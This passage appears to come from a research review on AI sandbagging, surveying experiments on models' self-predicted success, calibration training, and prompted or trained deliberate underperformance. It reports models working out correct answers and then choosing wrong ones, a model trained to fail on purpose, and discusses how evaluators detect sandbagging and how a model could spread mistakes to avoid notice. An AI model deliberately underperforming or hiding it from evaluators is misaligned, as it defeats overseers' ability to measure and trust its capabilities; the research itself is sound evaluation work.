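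Memorisation also raises the recorded success rates. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their fixes, evidently from training data. An agent that remembers a fix succeeds more often than its skill alone would allow, so its overconfidence looks smaller than it is.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Kaddour and colleagues used, are broken. An automated review with human supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken.

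If Kaddour and colleagues' sample resembles the whole benchmark, about 30 of their 100 tasks were broken. In the most extreme case, the agents solved all 30 and the tests rejected every solution, which would add 30 points to each success rate. A milder assumption is that the tests rejected everything on the broken tasks, but the agents had solved those tasks only as often as the sound ones. GPT's 35 recorded successes would then all come from the 70 sound tasks, so its true success rate would be 50%.

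| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Recorded success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence as recorded | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| If the agents solved broken tasks as often as sound ones | 23 points | 46 points | 22 points |
| If the agents solved every broken task | 8 points | 25 points | 4 points |

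The last row is a limit, not a realistic estimate, because an agent that solves at most half of the sound tasks is unlikely to have solved all the broken ones, some of which have misleading instructions. A random sample of 100 could also contain from about 22 to 38 broken tasks, which would move these figures by several points.

Even the milder assumption probably goes too far, because agents sometimes pass broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI's automated review flagged 4.1% of tasks for this fault, and its engineers flagged 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an audit of 100 random tasks, describes weak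 tests as the most common problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Weak tests and copied solutions would both hide overconfidence by raising the pass rate.

Faulty tests might explain much of the overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro, but they can't explain the poor discrimination between passing and failing patches. Suppose GPT-5.2-Codex had given the same high confidence to every correct patch and the same low confidence to every incorrect one, and the tests had wrongly rejected 30 correct patches. The 35 patches that passed and 30 of the 65 that failed would then have high confidence. A randomly chosen passing patch would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen failing one 35 times out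 of 65 and tie the rest of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. The actual AUROC was 0.58, and the top of its confidence interval was 0.70.

A sandbagging agent has to predict what the tests will accept, because the evaluator sees only the recorded score. It therefore makes little difference whether a wrong prediction comes from the agent's misjudgment or a faulty test. If GPT-5.2-Codex gave every patch its average estimate of a 73% chance of success and aimed for a score of 20%, it would score about 10%, even if some of the failed patches were correct.

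Overconfidence on this benchmark may also shrink as models pass more tasks, even if their self-knowledge doesn't improve. A model that passes 80% of the tasks can't be more than 20 points overconfident. An estimate of 73% was far too high for GPT-5.2-Codex but would be slightly too low for a model that passes 80%.

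## Experiments on feedback, training and costly decisions

In most of the experiments described so far, models predicted their success without being told whether they were right. People who keep failing at tasks they expected to complete usually lower their expectations or take on fewer tasks. Researchers have tested whether language models do the same when they are shown their results, and whether training can make their estimates more accurate.

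### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in sequence. Each contract was a Python task from the same benchmark as in their first experiment. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and whether it accepted. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code passed the tests. The model could still see the earlier contracts, solutions and results, as well as its profit so far. The researchers again switched off reasoning.

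Half of the contracts were for tasks that every model in the original group had solved, and half were for tasks that they had all failed. The researchers used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a row of nine once, so any run of earlier tasks was followed equally often by a solvable task and an unsolvable one. A model could learn from its record that it failed half the time, but could not use the order of its past successes and failures to predict the next result. As in the earlier simulation, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and one that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

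GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident. It accepted about as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, as a perfect forecaster would.

Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, so it got no better at telling good contracts from bad ones. It earned more because it stopped accepting the contracts it was least confident about, and its confidence had been slightly informative from the start. Its earnings depended on which contracts it accepted, since a contractor who chose half of them by coin toss would earn nothing.

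Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 contracts, and it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It estimates an 85% chance of success on 32 of those 50 and on 18 of the others, and a 70% chance on the rest. If it accepts anything above 50%, it takes all 100 and breaks even. If it raises its cut-off to 80%, it takes only the 50 it rated at 85%, succeeds on 32, fails on 18 and makes $14. Its AUROC is 0.64 in both cases because its estimates haven't changed.

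The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and several smaller models got worse at telling the contracts apart. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

Some of this remaining overconfidence is reasonable, because a model that accepts every contract has seen only eight results by then. If it started with an estimated success rate of 85% and gave that estimate as much weight as eight results, four failures in eight should lower it only to about 68%. A model also gets no feedback on contracts it declines, so one that had become too cautious would get little evidence of its mistake.

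The prompt probably also affected the results. It included a statement that failing on an accepted contract meant the model had been overconfident and should be "more judicious in the future". Sonnet 3.5 may have been following this advice rather than learning from its own results, although GPT-4.1 got the same advice and hardly changed.

### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated confidence did. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion, which they inferred from the models' cut-offs. They grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far, w, and found the level of confidence in each group that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These are the cut-offs that, as described earlier, predicted nearly all the decisions. A rational contractor whose chance of success is exactly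 at the cut-off, p, should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value the contractor places on having w dollars. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one at a time. If the cut-off is 70% when the contractor has made nothing, u(−1) is about −2.3, so losing a dollar matters 2.3 times as much as gaining one. With a cut-off of 50%, they would matter equally.

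By this measure, every model was risk-averse at every level of profit, though most were less risk-averse once they had lost more than two dollars. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models earned too little because those estimates were too high.

"Rational" is a fairly weak claim here. The equation implies that each extra dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before, which is positive for any cut-off between 0% and 100%. Any such set of cut-offs is therefore consistent with preferring more money to less. The analysis only tests whether decisions follow a cut-off at all, and a model that accepts nearly every contract will pass whatever its confidence. The result is most informative for models like Sonnet 3.5 that declined many contracts.

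The high cut-offs could also arise if a model had learned to discount its own percentages. It would then decline contracts it rated at 70%, just as a risk-averse model would. In that case, its decisions would reflect a more accurate estimate of its chances than the one it stated.

Still, the close match between stated confidence and the belief behind a decision suggests that the two are related, even when the model states its confidence and decides in the same reply. Kumaran and colleagues asked for confidence separately, before any mention of abstaining. In the four models they analysed, confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on the decision to abstain as other possible influences, such as the wording and topic of the question. The models also used their confidence to decide whether to abstain when the researchers set an explicit threshold and varied it. But the questions were multiple-choice,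 and the models gave their confidence in an answer they had already chosen.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that models act on their confidence. Models earned one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and lost up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should abstain unless it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, unless it is at least 99% confident. As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed.

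On a very hard set of expert questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 67% at penalties of 10 or more, but its choices matched its confidence only 26% of the time. Following its stated confidence would have reduced its losses by more than 80%. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

The models' choices did match their stated confidence fairly well when the penalty was five points or less. The one-for-one stakes in Barkan and colleagues' contracts fall in that range. But a highly confident model should usually answer when penalties are that low, so one that never abstained would also match its stated confidence.

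These results are consistent with each other if models use their confidence when deciding whether to attempt a task, but don't work out for themselves how confident they need to be. A model that was 80% confident might go ahead whether failure would cost it one dollar or a hundred. If so, stated confidence is a reasonable guide to which tasks a model will prefer, but a poor guide to whether it will hold back when failure is expensive. Barkan and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this because they never varied the penalty.

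*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method that apparently taught a small model to abstain more often as the required confidence rose. A model trained with an earlier method abstained about equally often at every level.

### Coaching with a scored game

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, tried to correct overconfidence without training the models. Each model first played a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, giving a confidence level with each answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 points and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then put a record of the game in front of each new question. The record listed every answer, confidence level and score, and noted whether the model had been overconfident.

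The full method, which also included an instruction to think step by step, reduced the average expected calibration error by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the reduction came from step-by-step reasoning, which lowered the error to 0.166 on its own. This was largely because accuracy rose from 64% to 78%, and a model that always reports 95% confidence is less overconfident when it answers more questions correctly. The game record alone lowered the error only to 0.279 and raised AUROC from 0.641 to 0.658. Adding the record to step-by-step reasoning improved calibration a little further but reduced AUROC slightly.

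The small benefit carried over to new material when the models played the game on misconceptions and then answered academic questions, trivia and school mathematics. Ten rounds worked about as well as 50, which suggests that models quickly gain what they can from such a record. Sonnet 3.5 had likewise adjusted by its fifth contract.

Fang and colleagues compared their scoring rule with a simpler one, in which a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses at the same confidence. The simpler rule doesn't reward honest reports of confidence, though they describe both rules as doing so. Under it, a model that is 60% sure does best by claiming the highest confidence allowed. The two rules still produced almost the same calibration, so the models were probably responding to the evidence of their past mistakes rather than to the incentives.

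### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make well-rewarded responses more likely. The usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = z − (q − z)²

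Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states after answering. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10% confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p and it states that as its confidence, its expected reward is p². It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

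The first term is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods could encourage this. Training meant to improve a model's self-knowledge would then teach it to underperform deliberately.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other benchmarks.

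| | Calibration error, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | Calibration error, other benchmarks | AUROC, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced the model's accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% with the usual reward). On questions similar to those in training, it nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also made the model's confidence useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct, whereas with the usual reward the ranking was about as good as chance. On the other benchmarks the ranking remained useful, but much of the calibration error returned.

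At least some of the gain in AUROC may have come from the model reporting information it already had. For the model trained with the usual reward, the probabilities of the words in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on similar questions, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50. On the other benchmarks, those probabilities reached only 0.60, so the new reward seems to have added something there.

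Later work has had mixed results with this kind of reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), for example, reports a 437-step training run on a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune the run, and a different kind of training reduced the same model's calibration error to 0.031.

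*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces, so a model that almost never gives 40% as its confidence has few chances to learn when 40% would be right. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward or one of three similar methods were all still overconfident on average on a set of mathematics problems.

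All of these models judged answers they had already worked out. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to give something closer to a confidence estimate in advance. The agent played text-based games in which it had to complete household tasks, and at every step it stated its chance of eventually succeeding. The reward depended on how well each estimate matched the outcome of the attempt.

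Across all steps, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara cautions that much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps were part of successful attempts.

Discrimination improved less. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step, before the agent had seen the effect of any action, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game the method improved that ability early in an attempt, but Hathidara trained the agent afresh on that game, so the result doesn't show that the skill transfers from one game to another.

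### Which error is likely to go first

Overconfidence seems easier to correct than weak discrimination, at least on familiar tasks, because the model only needs to know roughly how often it succeeds. Rescaling corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration but not its ranking, and Hathidara's agent improved far more in calibration than in discrimination.

Training may therefore correct the overconfidence that makes a model miss a target score before the model can judge individual tasks well. In the earlier example, a model that could solve half of a test but gave itself a 90% chance on every question aimed for 35% and scored 19%. If training brought its estimates down to 60%, it would score 29%, and at 50% it would hit the target. Evaluators could then no longer rely on undershooting to expose sandbagging.

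Barkan and colleagues' contract experiments are weaker support for this than they first appear. Sonnet 3.5 made more money mainly by accepting contracts only when its confidence was higher. Raising that cut-off doesn't help a model hit a target score, which requires accurate estimates. A model also doesn't usually learn its results during a test.

Damani and colleagues' results on other benchmarks point to the opposite conclusion, because the ranking held up there but the calibration did not. A model can't know how hard an unfamiliar test is until it has seen some results, whereas signs of difficulty such as missing information may be similar across tests. In the models that Kim and Moon trained, calibration held up on new kinds of visual task but the ranking did not. However, Kim and Moon compared whole kinds of task, while Damani and colleagues compared individual questions.

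A decisive test would be to train several large models to predict their success and then give them an unfamiliar benchmark, with no reasoning before the estimate and no feedback. If their average estimates were still 20 or 30 points too high but their AUROC was well above that of untrained models, discrimination would be the easier problem and undershooting would last longer than the other evidence suggests. Overconfidence that persisted in large models after well-tuned training would also count against the prediction. So far, it has persisted in a 14-billion-parameter model after a less careful training run.

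Developers have good reasons to do calibration training whatever its effect on sandbagging, because it makes models' stated confidence more accurate. A doctor who asks a model about a drug interaction is better off with an answer marked 55% sure than with a confident guess, and a company can send doubtful cases to a person. Damani and colleagues had uses like these in mind, and none of the work on calibration training described here was meant to help a model underperform.

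## Experiments that tell a model to perform at a lower level

To test whether models can score at a chosen level below their ability, researchers have told them to fail questions on dangerous subjects, to underperform in general, to get about two thirds of the answers right, and to answer as a schoolchild would. Barkan and colleagues instead used models' own estimates of their success to calculate what the models would score if they tried to underperform.

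### A simulation built on real estimates

Barkan and colleagues simulated deliberate underperformance in 15 models without having any model actually underperform. They put each model's estimates for the Python tasks into the equations described earlier to get the chance that it would deliberately fail each task, then applied those chances to its honest results. If a model had solved a task and had a 60% chance of deliberately failing it, the task counted as 0.4 of a right answer. A task the model had failed counted as zero.

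In the experiment's scenario, a regulation restricts any model that scores above GPT-4.1, which gives models a reason to aim for GPT-4.1's score. An alarm goes off if a model scores below Llama Scout, the weakest of the 15 models on these tasks. Every model scored low enough to set off the alarm, whether it saw one question at a time or the whole test, and changing the target made no real difference.

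Llama Scout also set off the alarm, although the alarm level was its own honest score. It overestimated its chances of success so much that, following the equations, it failed some tasks on purpose, when an honest attempt would have kept it under the limit. An overconfident weak model could therefore be caught underperforming on purpose when it had no need to.

When each model aimed for 70% of its honest score, only the Claude family came closer to the target as its models became more capable. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to improving self-knowledge.

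However, the same trend would appear if the models solved more tasks but were no better at predicting their own success. Suppose two models see one question at a time and both assign a 100% chance of success to every task. If they can solve 40% and 60% of the tasks, they will reach 40% and 60% of their targets, respectively. This would still happen with each target set at 70% of the model's honest score.

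The Llama and GPT families would count against this explanation if their more capable models also solved more of the Python tasks. But Barkan and colleagues ranked the models by combined results on four benchmarks, so a higher-ranked model may not be better at Python.

The simulation also assumes that a model would act on its stated estimates and carry out its plan without mistakes. In real attempts, van der Weij and colleagues' models came fairly close to their targets, but those attempts don't test the effect of overconfidence because the models could answer all the questions when they tried.

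### Failing one subject on request

A post on an online forum describes a small replication of an earlier sandbagging experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini answered multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their instructions were to give a wrong answer whenever a right one might help someone commit bioterrorism, build chemical weapons or commit cybercrime.

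Sonnet 5's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points in chemistry, 7 in computer security and 3 in biology. GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy fell by more than 25 points in both biology and chemistry, and by 8 in computer security. Both models' scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense barely changed.

To do this, or to fail any whole subject, a model must recognise the questions but need not predict which ones it would have answered correctly.

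Sonnet 5's small drop in biology may be misleading. The accuracy figures leave out questions a model refused to answer, and Sonnet 5 refused more than half of the biology questions. If it refused the ones that looked most dangerous, it would have been less likely to give wrong answers on purpose to the rest.

### Told only to underperform

Cacioli told three small models to "deliberately underperform" on questions with ten options, and none scored below the 10% that guessing would give. Cacioli also tried three other instructions, each on about a third of the questions: answer as a struggling undergraduate, disagree with the consensus answer, and pick the option least likely to be right. The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over physics, law, psychology and economics.

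| Instruction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| Deliberately underperform | 43% | 39% | 26% |
| Answer as a struggling undergraduate | 44% | 44% | 39% |
| Disagree with the consensus | 38% | 34% | 16% |
| Pick the least likely option | 6% | 5% | 21% |

The scores of 5% and 6% are about what Qwen and Phi would get if they avoided every answer they knew and guessed the rest. Allowing for lucky guesses in its 45% score, Qwen knows about 39% of the answers. Guessing on the other 61% would give it about 6%.

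Cacioli suggests that the instruction to underperform was too vague to make Qwen and Phi avoid right answers. A model can satisfy it by giving slightly worse answers, whereas an instruction to pick the least likely option gives it a definite procedure. Llama, by contrast, changed its answers a good deal when told to underperform, but it couldn't reliably pick wrong answers even when given the procedure.

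The test for below-chance scores could have missed some deliberate avoidance. With 500 questions per subject and a correction for testing 12 combinations of model and subject, only an accuracy of about 6% or lower would have counted as below chance. Llama's honest score in physics was 27%, which suggests that it knew about 19% of the answers. If it had avoided those and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 8% and probably gone unnoticed. But no model told to underperform scored below 15.6%, so the scores showed no sign of avoidance.

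Llama had instead shifted its answers towards E and F, whether or not they were right. This might have happened only because the test tended to put tempting wrong answers in those positions. To find out, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the same models 2,000 questions twice. The second time, the options had all moved along one to nine places, with those at the end going back to the start.

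When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51% of the time with the original answer order and 50% with the new one, so it evidently chose by position rather than by content. With the new order, it was right on 72% of the questions whose right answer was at E and on 4% of those whose right answer was at A.

Llama's overall spread of letters hardly changed when the answer options were reordered, but its individual answers were less consistent. Cacioli had decided in advance to conclude that Llama was choosing by position only if it kept the same letter on more than half of the questions. It kept the same letter on only 37% and chose the same answer in its new position on 20%. On the remaining 43% it did neither, although about three quarters of those answers were still E, F or G. The planned test was therefore inconclusive.

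The results also suggest that Llama was still using some of its knowledge. A model that chose E half the time without looking at the options would be right on about half of the questions whose answer was E, and on about 10% of all questions. Llama was right on 72% of the questions whose answer was E, and it scored 22% overall with the original order. It was more likely to choose an option when that option was correct, whereas a model trying to avoid right answers would be less likely to.

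An evaluator can easily detect a preference for one letter by counting how often the model chooses each one. Cacioli cautions that other unusual instructions might produce the same pattern in a model that isn't sandbagging, and that a more sophisticated model could sandbag without producing it. Phi's apparent preference for J in the earlier experiment did not reappear in the later one, so these preferences may not be stable.

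### Answering as a fifth-grader

Education researchers would like to try out test questions on language models before giving them to children. This works only if a model can make the mistakes a child would make. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who had given about 72,000 answers to questions about short texts.

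Researchers told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. The models answered the same questions as 1,198 real pupils. The pupils averaged 69%, while the models scored between 96% and 98.5%, with Gemini 3.7 Flash (98.5%) and GPT-5.4 (97.4%) the highest. Giving the instructions in Norwegian made little difference to the two models tested that way.

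The models could have produced these scores without misjudging the pupils. A model saw one question at a time, and if 70% of pupils get a question right, the typical pupil's answer is the right one. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right on most questions. To average 69%, a model would sometimes have to get fairly easy questions wrong, as some pupils do. The models rarely did this, although each simulated pupil answered separately and the settings allowed the answers to vary.

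In a further experiment, Balog and Bakken asked two of the models for a particular score by describing a below-average reader who gets 65% to 70% of the answers right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder questions. Llama-3.3-70B scored about 96%, almost the same as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 7.3 percentage points away from the real pupils' average. Balog and Bakken report the size of this gap but not its direction, so the score was about 61% or 76%, outside the requested range either way.

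Here Gemini actually attempted the task that Barkan and colleagues simulated, but overconfidence can explain very little of its error. It scored 97% when playing a typical fifth-grader, so it had little room to overestimate its ability. By the equation for one question at a time, overconfidence could have lowered its score by at most about two points. The rest of the error must have another cause, such as spoiling too many answers or too few.

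Balog and Bakken also took the answers the two models gave as a typical fifth-grader and randomly changed about 29% of the right ones to wrong ones, which was enough to match the pupils' average. In another version, a model read the text, wrote down four facts from it, and then answered the questions without seeing the text again.

The table shows how far each method's average was from the pupils', in percentage points. It also shows the rank correlation between how often the pupils and the model got each question right. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both, and 0 would mean no relationship between the two orders.

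| Method | Llama: distance from pupils' average | Gemini: distance from pupils' average | Llama: correlation | Gemini: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a typical fifth-grader | 27.9 | 28.5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Get 65% to 70% right | 27.7 | 7.3 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Researchers spoil random answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Answer from four remembered facts | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

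Random spoiling produced almost exactly the right average, using only the pupils' average and the model's. But it put the mistakes on the wrong questions, as the theory predicts. The other methods also produced patterns of mistakes quite unlike the pupils', compared with the correlation of 0.85 between two groups of real pupils. Gemini did somewhat better than random spoiling when asked to make its mistakes on harder questions.

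Limiting the models to four facts worked fairly well because they lacked some of the information they needed, so they made mistakes without deliberately choosing wrong answers. This makes the method useful for imitating children, but it is little help for sandbagging, because the model would have to withhold the information from itself.

### Asking for different levels

A model that can play a weak student should score lower in that role than when it plays a strong one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, told 21 models to answer as a weak, average or strong student. The questions came from an American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

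Telling models to be a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. It lowered accuracy in 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam, and raised it in 35. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 90.6% on the medical questions as a weak student and 89.5% normally. Llama-2-13B, a much older model, had the largest fall, at 5.5 points.

Li and colleagues argue that capable models can't set aside the answers they know. But they deliberately left each model to work out what a weak student would get wrong, so the models may not have known clearly what to do.

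Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, found much larger changes in some models. They gave 11 models 489 questions from American national tests for grades 4, 8 and 12, and told the models to answer as an average student in that grade. They then estimated where each model would rank among real students. A perfect imitation would rank at the 50th percentile.

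On grade 4 mathematics, OpenAI's o3-mini stayed at about the 98th percentile, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from the 89th to the 45th, close to the average student. On grade 4 reading, Qwen2.5-7B fell well below the average student, from the 98th percentile to the 5th. No combination of model and instruction matched the average student in every grade and subject.

Srivatsa and colleagues' most detailed instruction was for the model to consider whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to give the wrong answer that such a student would most likely choose. This instruction changed scores the most, though it didn't always bring them closer to the average.

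To follow that procedure well, a model has to identify which questions students find hard. Li and colleagues tested this by showing models each question with its answer and asking how difficult it would be for students. The rank correlation between the models' estimates and the real difficulty averaged only 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. The estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

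Questions that are hard for people are often easy for language models. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. A model that made its mistakes on the questions people find hardest would therefore imitate a weaker model poorly.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's difficulty ratings predicted its own mistakes. The average AUROC was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.67. They conclude that the models can't predict their own limitations. But they had asked the models to rate difficulty for students and had shown them the answers, so the result is weak evidence about how well the models would predict their own success if asked.

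### Why a model can fail on request but not play a weaker student

These results seem to conflict, since some models get questions wrong on request while others stay near their best when told to be mediocre. Differences in ability can't fully explain this, because Cacioli found both results in the same models. Qwen and Phi scored 5% or 6% when told to pick the least likely option, and 44% when told to answer as a struggling undergraduate.

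A model told to pick the least likely option can follow the same rule on every question, but a model told to play a weak student has to decide how many questions to get wrong, which ones, and what wrong answers to give. If it doesn't make those decisions, it will answer correctly.

Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, show how much a clearer instruction can help. They gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in school mathematics and told them to play a pupil who had mastered some areas but not others. The models had to answer correctly in the mastered areas and make consistent mistakes in the others. Some prompts contained only instructions, some only examples of right and wrong answers, and some both.

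The typical gap between the accuracy requested in an area and the accuracy achieved was 46 to 59 percentage points with only instructions or only examples. With both, the gap was 8 points for grade 4 and 12 points for grade 5.

Claude followed these combined prompts best. In the areas the pupil was supposed not to know, its accuracy fell to 7.6% of its normal level for grade 4 and 16.2% for grade 5, while its accuracy in the other areas stayed near normal. This is strong evidence that a capable model can answer as if it lacked knowledge it has. GPT-4o was less consistent and still answered 38% of the grade 4 fraction questions correctly when it was supposed to get them wrong.

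But Claude did not convincingly imitate a child who had never learned fractions. The questions had four options, so such a child would get about a quarter of them right by guessing. Claude got none of the grade 4 fraction questions right. It was using its knowledge of the right answers to avoid them, and an evaluator could tell this from its below-chance score.

To produce Apartsin and colleagues' results, a model therefore needs to recognise the area and know the right answer, but it doesn't need to predict its own success. Failing to play a weaker student isn't evidence of poor self-knowledge either. Llama-3.3-70B failed because it didn't deliberately answer enough questions wrongly. It answered almost every reading question correctly, so it could have assumed that it would always succeed and reached 65% to 70% by giving wrong answers to about a third of the questions.

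This kind of failure usually makes a model score too high, while the overconfidence in Barkan and colleagues' simulation makes it score too low. If both happened at once, they could cancel out. The overconfident model in the earlier example could solve half of a 100-question test. Its target was 35%, but it scored about 19% because it spoiled 61 answers. If it had spoiled only 30, it would have answered 70 honestly and got half of them right, for a score of exactly 35%.

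A model that hits its target score may therefore still be badly overconfident. To check, researchers would need to use a test on which it scores about 50% when it tries its best, record its predictions of success beforehand, and identify which answers it got wrong on purpose. They could then compare its success on the questions it tried to answer correctly with those predictions.

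## Underperformance that is trained in or provoked by the situation

In other experiments, researchers gave models a reason to score low or trained them to do so. The models still needed a way to choose which answers to get wrong, but none of the three main experiments required a model to predict its own success. The models instead relied on a count of right answers, solved the question first, or relied on a weaker model's mistakes.

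### When a high score counts against the model

In Haroen and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, Kimi K2.6 was given a count of its right answers, which had already reached the limit, so it only had to get the next question wrong. It wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list, so almost anything it made up would be wrong.

The training on invented documents raised Kimi's rate of deliberate failure from 43% to 96%. It changed what Kimi believed about the test rather than what it knew about its own abilities. Haroen and colleagues had another language model classify Kimi's reasoning by whether Kimi believed the note about the test. Before the training, Kimi believed the note on 42% of the questions and doubted it on 50%. It deliberately failed about 95% of the questions where it believed the note and 6% of those where it doubted it. After the training, it believed the note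 on 96% of the questions and failed nearly all of them. Without the note, Kimi never failed a question on purpose, before or after the training.

The new belief also carried over to six variations of the scenario, which had different organisations or differently worded notes. The rate of deliberate failure on them rose from 47% to 86%.

Staying under a score limit is easier than hitting a target score. On a 20-question test with a limit of ten correct answers, a model can try ten questions and deliberately fail the rest. This keeps it within the limit, however poorly it predicts its own success. But it may score lower than it needs to. If it can solve half the questions, it will get about five right, when an honest attempt at all 20 would have given it about ten.

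A model that could solve the whole test could use a running score to get the first ten questions right and the last ten wrong, but an evaluator would easily notice that pattern. To spread its mistakes believably, the model would again need some idea of which questions were hard.

### Solving the question first

Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, warned three models from 2024 that they would lose the ability being tested if they scored high. In comparison runs, he told the same models that they would lose it if they scored low. A mild warning against high scores changed results by less than five percentage points, but a much more forceful one usually lowered them sharply.

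| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.8% → 26.5% | 97.8% → 4.0% | 98.2% → 8.3% |
| Mathematical word problems | 94.7% → 17.5% | 93.2% → 39.8% | 96.0% → 23.2% |
| Science and technology questions | 80.3% → 57.3% | 81.8% → 68.2% | 73.5% → 33.3% |
| Writing Python functions | 87.2% → 86.6% | 82.9% → 54.9% | 86.6% → 0% |

The models' written reasoning shows how they knew which questions to fail. When GPT-4o mini was asked to add 385 and 898, it worked out that the answer was 1,283, option D. It then wrote that it had to choose a wrong answer, and chose A. Because it solved the question before deciding to fail, it didn't need to estimate in advance how likely it was to succeed.

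The sample arithmetic questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. GPT-4o mini and Llama scored far below that, which also shows that they were working out correct answers and avoiding them. An evaluator could detect their underperformance from their total scores alone. Claude scored 26.5%, which looks like guessing, although it had almost certainly worked out most of the answers.

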